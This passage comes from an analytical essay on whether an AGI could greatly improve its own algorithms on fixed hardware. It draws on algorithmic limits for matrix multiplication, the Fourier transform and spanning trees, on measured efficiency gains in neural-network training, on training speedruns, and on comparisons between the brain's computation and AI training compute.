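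Some of the largest gains also left little room for further improvement. One example is solving Poisson's equation, which describes gravitational and electric fields, in three dimensions. A program divides space into a grid with *n* points along each side and calculates a value for each of the *n*³ points. Gaussian elimination, the classical way to solve systems of equations, takes about *n*⁷ steps even when it exploits the regular shape of the grid. Multigrid methods first solve the problem on coarser grids, which have fewer points, and use those answers to correct the solution on the fine grid. They take only about *n*³ steps. For *n* = 64, this reduces the number of steps by a factor of 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, which turns six months of computing into about a second. Any program must write down *n*³ values, so no later algorithm can improve on multigrid by more than a constant factor.

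All these gains came while computers were also getting faster. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, Hanson considered why hardware and algorithms had improved by such similar amounts. One possible answer is that there are always plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, but researchers can't explore most of them until they have enough computing power. If this is right, the historical rates overstate what an AGI could achieve on fixed hardware, because some of the apparent progress in software depended on faster hardware.

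### Three problems with known limits

The argument from waste depends on how much further algorithms can be improved, which past improvement doesn't show. In the autumn of 2026, new results showed how much improvement was still possible on three problems that computer scientists had studied for decades. AI found the results on matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform.

Matrix multiplication is the most relevant of these algorithms to AI, because neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). The schoolbook method uses *n*³ multiplications for two matrices with *n* rows and columns. In 1969 Volker Strassen found that if each matrix is cut into four blocks, seven block multiplications are enough instead of eight. Doing the same inside every block reduces the total to about *n*^2.81. The lowest possible power is called the exponent of matrix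 multiplication. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, traces how decades of further work lowered the best known upper bound on the exponent to 2.371177. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that colleagues were often extremely confident that it was exactly 2.

They were wrong. The exponent is 9/4, or 2.25. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that it is no higher than this. Pass soon proved the same bound by a different and more explicit route, and Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) also supplied an algorithm. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent is no lower. Previous lower bounds had shown only that a constant multiple of *n*² multiplications was necessary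 (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). A computer can check the proof, and Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) records a successful check with two separate programs.

For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, and ignoring constant factors, going from *n*^2.371 to *n*^2.25 cuts the work about threefold. An exponent of 2 would have cut it another tenfold. Researchers who believed an exponent of 2 was possible therefore thought the work could be cut about thirtyfold at this size, when the actual limit was about threefold.

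The Fourier transform computes the strength of each frequency in a signal, such as a sound recording, from *N* samples. Calculating each frequency separately takes about *N*² steps. The fast Fourier transform, which Cooley and Tukey published in 1965, transforms the odd-numbered and even-numbered samples separately and then combines the results. It splits each half the same way, so it needs only about *N* log *N* steps. For 2²⁰ samples (about a million), that is about 50,000 times fewer steps.

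Nobody knew whether the remaining factor of log *N* was necessary. In early October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that reduced it by a tiny amount, which Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, described as faster in "some VERY theoretical sense". The full answer followed on 24 November. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) explains that it applies to linear circuits, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. In that model the transform takes about *N* times the square root of log *N* steps, and no algorithm can do meaningfully better. For 2²⁰ samples log *N* is 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the method engineers had used for sixty years could be improved four- to fivefold at most, before constants.

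The third problem is to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The references in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026) run from Otakar Borůvka's paper of 1926 to an algorithm by Khanna, Putterman and Song from November 2026. The new algorithm takes time proportional to the number of links and makes no random choices. Any method has to look at every link, so further speedups can be no more than a constant factor.

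Borůvka's method was already quite good. It joins each point to its nearest neighbour, treats each connected group as a single point, and repeats. Every round at least halves the number of groups, so a million points need at most 20 rounds. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle replaced the 20 with a factor that grows so slowly that it never exceeds about 4 in practice. Two years later, Pettie and Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved it optimal up to a constant factor, but they couldn't say how fast it was. The 2026 result implies that their algorithm runs in linear time, so researchers had reached the limit 24 years before anyone could show where it was.

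The table compares each starting method, and the best method before the autumn of 2026, with the limit. All figures ignore constant factors.

| Problem and size | Excess work in the starting method | Excess work in the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication, side 10,000 | 1,000 times | 3 times |
| Fourier transform, 2²⁰ samples | 230,000 times | 4.5 times |
| Minimum spanning tree, a million points | 20 times | up to about 4 times |

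The first methods for these three problems ranged from slightly to extremely wasteful, so knowing that a method is the first tells us little by itself about how far it is from the limit. After decades of work, the methods for all three were within a factor of five of the limit. But these are famous problems that attracted a great deal of effort, not a random sample, and less popular problems may have more room for improvement.

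The results support the other half of the argument from waste more, the half about the ability to find improvements. Experts had missed a faster Fourier transform since 1965, and AI found one and then proved the limit within about two months. Experts were also unreliable about where the limits lay. *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) lists other recent AI results, including a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, the widely used assumption that the time needed to solve certain logical formulas must grow exponentially in the worst case. The critic can still claim that some thinking is hard for every algorithm, because growth can be slower than exponential and still be far too fast to be practical. But limits that researchers have only assumed are much weaker evidence for that claim than limits they have proved.

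### Fewer steps on paper and faster computers

None of these discoveries will help data centres much soon. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it outperforms the alternatives only on inputs too large to occur in practice. Vitalik thinks most, but not all, of the recent AI-found algorithms are galactic.

Pass's matrix algorithm shows where the large constants come from. Its basic trick obtains *c* + 2 results from *c* multiplications of polynomials by arranging the inputs so that most of the unwanted terms cancel, leaving room for an additional result. The inputs must be slightly longer, which offsets much of the saving. To achieve a net saving, the algorithm applies the trick in many variables at once. With *n* variables, it bundles together *c*ⁿ multiplications, which is ten billion when *c* and *n* are both 10. The exponent approaches 9/4 only as *c* grows without limit.

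If the hidden constant were a million, the new algorithm would become faster than the schoolbook method only when the matrices had 100 million rows and columns. One such matrix has 10¹⁶ entries and would fill 20 million gigabytes at two bytes per entry.

Constants are usually less of a problem than this. Sherry and Thompson could count the actual steps in the first and last algorithms for 65 per cent of their families, and the gains were almost the same as those calculated from complexity alone. The main exception they gave was fast matrix multiplication. They also cautioned that steps are hardest to count in the most complicated algorithms, where constants are likely to be largest.

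Even an algorithm with small constants may not save time. Maier points out that moving data in and out of memory takes most of a real Fourier transform's running time, and the linear-circuit model doesn't count it. The model also allows weights of any size, including ones that would cause large rounding errors on a real chip. An engineer may therefore do better by rearranging the old algorithm to suit the chip's memory than by adopting one with fewer steps.

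The lower bounds have more practical meaning than the new algorithms, because they apply to every algorithm for the task. OpenAI's matrix paper shows that multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For *n* = 10,000, this is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method. An AGI that used the schoolbook method on matrices of this size could therefore cut its multiplications by at most a factor of 2,000 through better matrix multiplication, and constant factors would probably keep the reduction far smaller. As with sorting, the limit holds only for the exact task that the proof describes, so it doesn't prevent the AGI from using fewer or smaller matrices, or from accepting approximate products.

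### Learning as an unusual algorithmic problem

Textbook problems are an imperfect guide to AGI mainly because of this freedom to change the task. A minimum spanning tree problem has an exact answer, while "learn to do research from text and practice" does not, and an AGI's designers can change the data, the network and the training method. Sherry and Thompson left out approximate algorithms, yet nearly everything a neural network does is approximate. A loosely specified problem offers more ways to improve, but it also makes it very hard to prove that any particular amount of improvement is possible.

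Learning algorithms are also younger. People have worked on spanning trees for a century and on fast matrix multiplication for 57 years, while the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. This suggests more room for improvement remains, though less than the dates alone imply. AI companies have put far more money and effort into transformers than anyone put into spanning trees.

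Machine learning was one of Grace's six areas, and in 2013 it looked like the one closest to its limits. Accuracy in many tasks was rising ever more slowly. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had the impression that software for vision and language usually levelled off well below human ability and then improved extremely slowly. Roger Moore, a speech researcher, thought that the error rate for transcribing conversation was approaching 20 to 50 per cent and would stay there. Today's systems are far beyond those levels, so the apparent limits came from the methods of the time, not the tasks themselves.

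The change had already begun when Grace was writing. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton's team won a major image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, compared with about 25 per cent for everyone else. Yann LeCun, who had developed the type of network they used, told a correspondent of Grace's project that the method was well established. He thought the team succeeded because it had written a very efficient version for graphics chips. This let it train a network in about a week on a single machine and spend eight months trying refinements. The case supports the argument from waste, because most of the field had used worse methods for years while a much better one was available. It also fits Hanson's explanation, because nobody could have run those experiments at that speed without the new chips.

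## Measured efficiency gains in training neural networks

An early measurement of software progress in deep learning used AlexNet, the network with which Hinton's team won the 2012 image-recognition contest, as its baseline. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown reported in 2020 that the least computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year, thanks to newer methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) summarise this work in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, then use experiments to investigate where such gains come from.

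The 44-fold figure is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed to reach a given performance. To measure one, a researcher trains models of several sizes with each method and picks a level of performance that both can reach. If the old method needs 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach it and the new one needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the gain is threefold. If the old method with compute *C* performs as well as the new one with *C*/*f*(*C*), the gain is *f*(*C*). Researchers have usually treated *f* as a constant, which would mean that a method that saves two thirds of the computation in a small experiment also saves two thirds in the largest training run.

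The best-known estimate for language models is less direct. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of published language models and estimated that the computation needed for a given performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, halving roughly every eight months. Their method assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill objected that this is false, and that developers with more computing power may also have better software. Whitfill argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

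### Estimates of the current rate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives a range from 2024, an efficiency gain of two- to sixfold a year. Newer estimates vary more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines the results of many tests into a single scale of capability and compares it with training compute. It finds a gain of about ninefold a year among the models with the best software at each date, with estimates from 3 to 40. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the falling price of using AI models that anyone can download. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it finds a gain of about threefold a year, mostly in the efficiency of running models rather than training them.

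Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by a researcher who worked on the 22,000-fold estimate, gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike most estimates, this one includes post-training, in which developers improve a model that has already learned to predict text, for example by training it on problems with checkable answers.

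The range is so wide because companies rarely publish how much compute they use, and tests become too easy to track progress over long periods. Small samples can also produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, this is a fivefold gain in a month, or more than 200-million-fold in a year. Comparing models released further apart gives a more believable rate. The small model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a standard test of knowledge, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year.

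Even the best guess, that software becomes ten times more efficient each year, is hard to reconcile with how little the models have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's software should be about a million times more efficient. Both are transformers, and their design differences don't look large enough to explain such a gain. Epoch AI considers two explanations, both of which matter for takeoff: some methods save more computation in larger training runs, and much of the progress may come from better data.

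### Gains that grow with the training run

Gundlach and colleagues tested the effect of size by training small networks with old and new components. The first set of experiments were ablations, in which they changed one component at a time in a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and measured the computation needed to reach a fixed loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so lower is better.

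Each component made only a modest difference. Moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range gave the largest efficiency gain, 1.87-fold. Replacing an older rule for adjusting the parameters with the current standard gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of representing each token's position gave a 1.44-fold gain. A newer activation function, which each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave a 1.17-fold gain. The choice of schedule for slowing learning during training changed efficiency by less than 5 per cent.

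These gains did not multiply. When the researchers reverted four components at once to imitate an early transformer, the product of the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold difference, but the measured difference was 1.33-fold. Multiplying the individual gains also predicted that the modern transformer would have a 21.7-fold advantage over a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the type of network that transformers replaced in language modelling. The measured advantage was 7.9-fold. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T. An old component does unusually badly in a new network, which makes its replacement look more valuable than it was. An AGI with a hundred improvements that each work well alone might likewise gain far less from combining them than multiplying their separate gains would suggest.

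The 7.9-fold advantage applies only to tiny training runs. In their next experiments, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. They subtracted 1.9 from every loss, their estimate of the loss that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. The remaining loss scaled as *C*^−0.093 for the transformers and *C*^−0.067 for the LSTMs, where *C* is the training compute. To match a transformer that uses *C*, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to *C*^(0.093/0.067), or about *C*^1.39, so the transformer's advantage grows as *C*^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for each tenfold increase in *C*. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4.

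The transformer is therefore a scale-dependent improvement, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the training run. Most later changes to transformers don't seem to be scale-dependent. The early-style transformer improved with compute at an exponent of 0.089, almost as steeply as the modern one, so the components that separate them should give similar gains at every size.

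The other scale-dependent change corrected how developers divided compute between larger models and more training text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022 the team that trained a model called Chinchilla showed that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion. The two recipes perform about equally well in runs the size Kaplan's team tested, but the newer one has a growing advantage in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published formulas instead of measuring it.

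They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the typical budget of a notable model in 2023. At that size, the switch from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold, and everything else together 2.6-fold. The product is about 3,360-fold, within a factor of 6.5 of the older 22,000-fold estimate. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total. In a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, software progress over the whole period might be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from ten years of Moore's law, the regular improvement in computer chips.

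The 88 per cent figure depends on a large extrapolation. The experiments end at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, or below 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the 2023 figures lie four or five orders of magnitude beyond the data. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the experiments at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain. Another weakness is that few people have tried to train large LSTMs well. Researchers took years to learn how to scale transformers, and the same effort on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap.

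The result could also understate the role of size. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which divide part of the network into many "experts" and use only a few for each token. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies that found larger gains, sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one and twentyfold at 10²⁰ in the other, and in both the gain kept growing with compute. A commenter under MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explained that some experiments underestimate the gain because they give mixture-of-experts models and ordinary transformers the same balance of size and training text, when the two need different balances. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also found that the most effective innovations used by the Chinese company DeepSeek work best at scale.

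I find the direction of the result much more convincing than the exact share of 88 per cent. The experiments directly measured the growing gap between LSTMs and transformers, though only in small networks, whereas the share depends on extrapolating far beyond the data.

### Gains from better data

Gundlach and colleagues used the same training text throughout, so their experiments couldn't detect progress that came from choosing better text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that better text produced most of the measured gains. Llama 2, a language model from 2023, learned mainly from lightly filtered web pages. The newer Qwen3 learned from vast amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions that other programs had generated to improve its performance on such tasks. Nobody tests models on obscure forum posts from 2008, but Millidge suspects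 that Llama 2 would do better on them than Qwen3.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the gains from better data and better model designs separately. They trained publicly documented model designs from 2019 to 2025 on public text collections from the same period, in different combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Because loss on one collection can't be compared with loss on another, they scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, better data gave a 12-fold efficiency gain and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain.

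Multiplying these figures gives about 44-fold, but the combined gain over the six years was only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. The ablations showed the same gap between separate and combined gains. The yearly rate is also far below the estimates from published models. Patel and Han suggest several reasons, including that the runs were too small to benefit from scale-dependent methods and that they did not test text written by AI or paid experts.

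| Estimate | Basis | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Hundreds of published language models | about 3 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Prices of downloadable models | about 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models with the best software at each date | about 9 times |
| Epoch AI | Judgement, including post-training | about 10 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to growing budgets | 2.1 times |
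| Patel and Han | Small experiments at a fixed budget | 1.57 times |

The controlled experiments give lower rates than the observations of published models. This is partly because the experiments leave out real progress, especially in post-training, and partly because the observations include gains from sources other than better methods, such as larger training runs and training models specifically to do well on tests.

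Some data gains would also be of little use to an AGI trying to surpass itself. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities and needed only 3 per cent of its training compute. This is a more than thirtyfold gain in efficiency if we count only the small model's training compute. But the developer has to train the larger model first, and imitating it doesn't produce a more capable model. Distillation could still let an AGI run many more copies of a roughly equivalent model on the same chips.

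### What this implies for takeoff on fixed hardware

If an AGI has to improve itself without new chips, its largest training run can't keep growing as training runs have in the past. Part of what researchers have measured as software progress depends on that growth and would stop immediately. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same methods but ever more compute. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, over which they are assumed to have a constant twofold advantage. With LSTMs as the baseline, added compute alone therefore looks like exponential progress in methods.

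Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, Forethought estimates how much fixed compute would have slowed past efficiency gains. As training runs grew between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, so the compute needed for the same performance halved about every seven months. If runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have risen only 155-fold, with a halving time of about 13 months. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain came from the transformer, so without another discovery of that size, progress at fixed compute would be much slower still.

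Past rates therefore overstate what an AGI could achieve on fixed hardware if it had to continue the same kind of progress. This weakens the claim that improvements would come quickly. It is weaker evidence about how many improvements remain, because scale dependence also makes a late discovery more valuable. Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation implies that a company still using LSTMs in 2023 could have cut its training compute about 1,300-fold by discovering the transformer and the right balance of model size and training text. An AGI would start with much larger computers, so if it is missing an idea as important as the transformer, the gain from finding it could be very large and arrive all at once.

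The disagreement is then about whether such ideas exist and how an AGI would find them. Forethought describes possible improvements as separate pools, each available only once training runs are large enough for its methods to matter. Researchers have had little time to explore the newest pools, and past progress is a poor guide to what they contain. Forethought concludes that this dependence on scale could make an intelligence explosion on fixed compute either more or less likely. Its reasons for expecting larger pools at larger scales are only analogies, such as the greater gains from organising 10,000 people well than from organising ten.

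Epoch AI is more sceptical and makes the familiar objection that somebody should already have found any easy gains at fixed compute. This objection is strong for methods that help in small experiments, which thousands of researchers can run, but weaker for methods that help only in the largest runs, which very few companies can afford.

Finding those methods takes a lot of compute. A scale-dependent method may look unimpressive in a small test. Other methods can fail at scale after promising small tests, and Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, has described many such innovations. An AGI on fixed hardware would have to take the compute for large tests from its other work. However, it could avoid some of them by training models at several small sizes and extrapolating the trend, as Gundlach and colleagues did. Forethought also argues that important methods become easy to notice once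 runs are large enough. In 2026, for example, even a badly written transformer would easily outperform an LSTM.

Researchers may also have found scale-dependent methods because those were the ones they needed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme model of scale dependence, in which capability is software quality *A* times training compute *T* as long as *A* is smaller than *T*, but can never exceed *T*². In this model, software improvements soon stop helping once compute stops growing. The paper also points out that companies whose training runs were growing several-fold a year had good reason to develop methods that suited large runs. If compute were fixed, an AI might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories with little compute already do to some extent. The experiments of Gundlach and colleagues can't rule this out,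 because they tested only methods that the field had already adopted.

An AGI might also get around the limit by improving its data, for example by writing better practice problems for itself, which would not require larger training runs. Patel and Han report a comment by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by trial and error. However, choosing data more carefully may help large models less than small ones. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering helps when compute is limited, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are also selections from the same archive of web pages, and repeated selection from a fixed archive must eventually stop helping.

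These arguments also affect policy. One proposed treaty would limit training runs to 10²⁴ FLOP and restrict research on algorithms, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Forethought argues that if most of that fall came from larger runs, the cap would work better by itself and research would need less restriction. Epoch AI considers a software intelligence explosion less likely because of scale dependence, but doesn't rule it out. It adds that faster measured progress makes an explosion seem more likely, since it raises estimates of the returns to software research.

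### Speedruns

Speedruns test more directly how much waste a working program contains, because the contestants keep the task and the hardware the same. In the NanoGPT speedrun, which began in May 2024, contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips to train a small language model until it predicts web text as well as GPT-2, and the shortest training time wins.

The first program took 45 minutes. After nearly 100 records, the time had fallen to 39.9 seconds, about 68 times faster. On 28 October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) described a program that takes 6.7 seconds, a total speedup of about 400-fold in two and a half years. All of these programs ran on the same type and number of chips.

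Progress was uneven. Most records since January 2025 reduced the training time by less than 2 per cent. Then one set of changes reduced it by 41 per cent, and Brunborg's reduced it by a further 83 per cent. Observers had already underestimated how much improvement was left. A commenter under *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recalled that the contest had seemed to reach its limit after a 15-fold improvement in about eight months. A long run of tiny gains is therefore weak evidence that a program is close to optimal.

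Brunborg's improvement uses the computer's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle, to build a table from 37 billion tokens of text while the H100s train the model. The table records which tokens follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them. This helps most with text that appears only a few times, which language models learn badly. On passages from *Moby-Dick*, *The Merchant of Venice* and similar texts, Brunborg's model has a loss between 0.03 and 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Most of the total gain, however, comes from more ordinary phrases.

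The record is good evidence that skilled people can overlook a large inefficiency in a program for years. It is weaker evidence that an AGI could become six times more capable in the same way. The contest is based on predicting web text, and a table that completes a quotation improves the prediction without making the model better at reasoning. The program also saves time partly by using much more text than the model trains on. As with radix sort, the improvement depends on information that earlier programs did not use.

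Other features of the contest limit what we can infer from it about an AGI. The records are measured in seconds, so they include gains from moving data between chips faster and from less precise arithmetic, which need not reduce the number of operations. These gains are real on fixed hardware, but large AI companies already employ people to find them and may have fewer left to find. The contest's first program was also far less refined than a product on which a company has spent billions of dollars. Finally, the model is tiny, and a method that helps it may not help a large one. Some methods do transfer, such as Muon, a rule for adjusting parameters that came out of the speedrun and has since helped to train large commercial models.

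The NanoGPT result is not unique. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* describes a newer contest to minimise training time on one chip for networks that make predictions from tables of data. Contestants cut the time from 74.32 minutes to 0.92 minutes, an 81-fold improvement, and the fastest program needs 22 times fewer artificial datasets. AI models can now find such gains too. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 runs by 18 AI models on a version of the NanoGPT contest. The best model closed 82 per cent of the gap to the human record.

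Speedruns thus support a limited form of the argument from being first. A first working program for training a small network can be at least 80 or 400 times slower than necessary on the same chips, depending on the contest. Neither contest has a known lower bound on training time, so the remaining room for improvement could be large or almost nothing. Nobody has run a comparable public test on a company's most advanced system.

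### Learning more from the same data

The NanoGPT Slowrun is a contest to train language models on only 100 million tokens of text, with no limit on computation. *NanoGPT Slowrun Achieves 10x Data Efficiency Breakthrough in Language Model Training*, by sdpmas, reports a tenfold gain in data efficiency. The winning system is an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several models. Each model has 1.8 billion parameters, for a total of 18 billion. Trained on 100 million tokens, the ensemble predicts text as well as a standard model trained on a billion.

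The tenfold saving in data requires much more computation. A common rule of thumb from the Chinchilla work is 20 tokens per parameter, so a billion tokens would suit a model with 50 million parameters. Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. By this formula, the small model would need 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the ensemble would need about 1.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for a single pass through its smaller text, or 36 times as much. Contestants usually train their models on the text many times, which increases the computation further.

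The experiment shows that standard training wastes data, at least for small models, but not that it wastes computation. Where text is plentiful, using the same computation to train on additional text would usually achieve more. Nobody knows whether the tenfold saving in data would persist in a model thousands of times larger, or whether a better method could achieve it without the extra computation.

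## Comparing AI training with human learning

The human brain is the only working example we can use to estimate how much computation it takes to train a competent researcher. Experiments on small networks can't establish this. A person can learn to do AI research in about thirty years, so at least one learning algorithm can train a researcher using the computation a brain performs in that time. If training the first AGI takes thousands of times more, a much more efficient algorithm exists, even if nobody knows how to write it. This is the nearest thing to a proof that large gains are possible, but it only supports gains up to the brain's level, and any beyond that need a separate argument.

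### A lifetime of learning in FLOP

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a lifetime of learning takes

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

The brain's speed is the uncertain part. Researchers usually estimate it by counting synapses, the connections between neurons. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency*, an essay by an engineer who works on neural networks and graphics chips, makes a simple estimate of this kind. The brain has roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, and each passes on a signal an average of about once every two seconds, which makes 10¹⁴ synaptic operations per second. If each operation counts as one to ten FLOP, the brain does 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Yudkowsky's cruder figure of 10¹⁶ assumes that synapses fire 100 times a second, far above the average rate. Joseph Carlsmith's detailed report for Open Philanthropy has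 a median of about 10¹⁵. Cannell considers that median reasonable but thinks the report's range is much too wide.

In a later essay, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Cannell allowed for a higher figure. The brain's connections are sparse, while chips are built to multiply dense tables of numbers, so a chip might need 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to do the same work. A lifetime of learning would then take between 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

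Counting FLOP also leaves out the time it takes to move data. A synapse stores the strength of its connection where it is used, but a graphics chip has to fetch each parameter from memory. By Cannell's figures, the chip can do about a thousand calculations in the time it takes to fetch one number. AI companies make up for this by processing many examples each time they fetch a parameter, but a system that learned from a single stream of experience, as a person does, couldn't do this as easily. The brain's algorithm might therefore run badly on existing chips, even if it needs only 10²⁴ FLOP. This weakens the proof somewhat, because the argument from waste concerns gains on the hardware an AGI would actually have.

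### The gap between the brain and AI

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) compares the brain's 10²⁴ FLOP with an assumed 10²⁸ FLOP for the first AI that can do all the work of an AI company's researchers. The gap is four orders of magnitude, but because both figures are uncertain, the paper uses a range of two to six.

The comparison assumes that the trained AI does as much work per FLOP as a human expert. If it could do an expert's work with a tenth of the brain's computation, part of the extra training would have gone toward reducing the computation needed to run it, and the gap would overstate the inefficiency of AI training.

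The assumption of 10²⁸ FLOP is plausible but could be too high. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's estimates, lists the training run for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as the largest known, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 940 times the estimate for a human lifetime. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the largest runs would reach 10²⁸ FLOP in early 2028. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no compute estimate, so a larger run may already have taken place.

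Some leading models use much less training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic that most of its recent frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the training that follows text prediction, and that many used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more. If a company fully automated AI research with a model trained on 10²⁶ FLOP, the gap to the brain would be two orders of magnitude, the bottom of Forethought's range. Efficiency gains that people make before that point also leave less for the AI to find.

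The 10²⁴ figure leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a child starts with. This omission matters much more for how hard it would be to discover an algorithm as good as the brain's than for how efficient that algorithm would be once found. The human genome holds at most about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, and a company could copy a program of that size into every training run without repeating the search that produced it.

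### From human learning to the limits

Human learning is probably not the best possible either. Forethought lists seven ways to improve on it and gives each a range:

| Source of improvement | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More data | 10 to 100,000 times | Upper end calculated from a formula for language models |
| Relevant data | 3 to 10 times | Rough count of hours spent studying |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times | Guess |
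| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | Guess |
| Variation between people | 3 to 10 times | Guess informed by differences in human ability |
| Better learning rules | 3 to 30 times | Guess |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times | Guess |

The largest factor comes from the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a parameter, a brain should learn from 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of data. A person who takes in one piece a second for thirty years gets about 10⁹, which is one two-millionth of that amount. Under the rule, most of the brain's connections are wasted on so little experience, and a smaller network with more data could learn as much with far less computation. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu calculated a saving of 4.5 orders of magnitude. Forethought suggests that brains have too little data because animals don't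 live long enough to collect more.

This is the only factor with a formula behind it, but the formula evidently doesn't describe the brain. According to the version published with Chinchilla, a model with about 250 million parameters, trained on eight billion tokens, would learn as much as a brain with 10¹⁴ parameters and 10⁹ pieces of data. That model would be a sixth of the size of GPT-2, which was far from able to do research. A brain must therefore learn far more from each experience than a transformer learns from each token. If it learns a thousand times more and the formula otherwise holds, the reduction in training compute falls from a factor of tens of thousands to about 200. Forethought acknowledges that the brain may follow a completely different rule, and the low end of its range is a factor of only ten.

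The estimate for relevant data uses simpler arithmetic. A human expert in machine learning spends at most eight hours a day, or a third of the time, on focused, relevant study, and probably much less because people also study unrelated subjects such as poetry and history. An AI could spend all its training on machine learning. It could also learn from better material than people do, including demonstrations by AI systems that are already better than any human. Forethought estimates that this would help by a factor of 3 to 300, but has no measurements to support that range.

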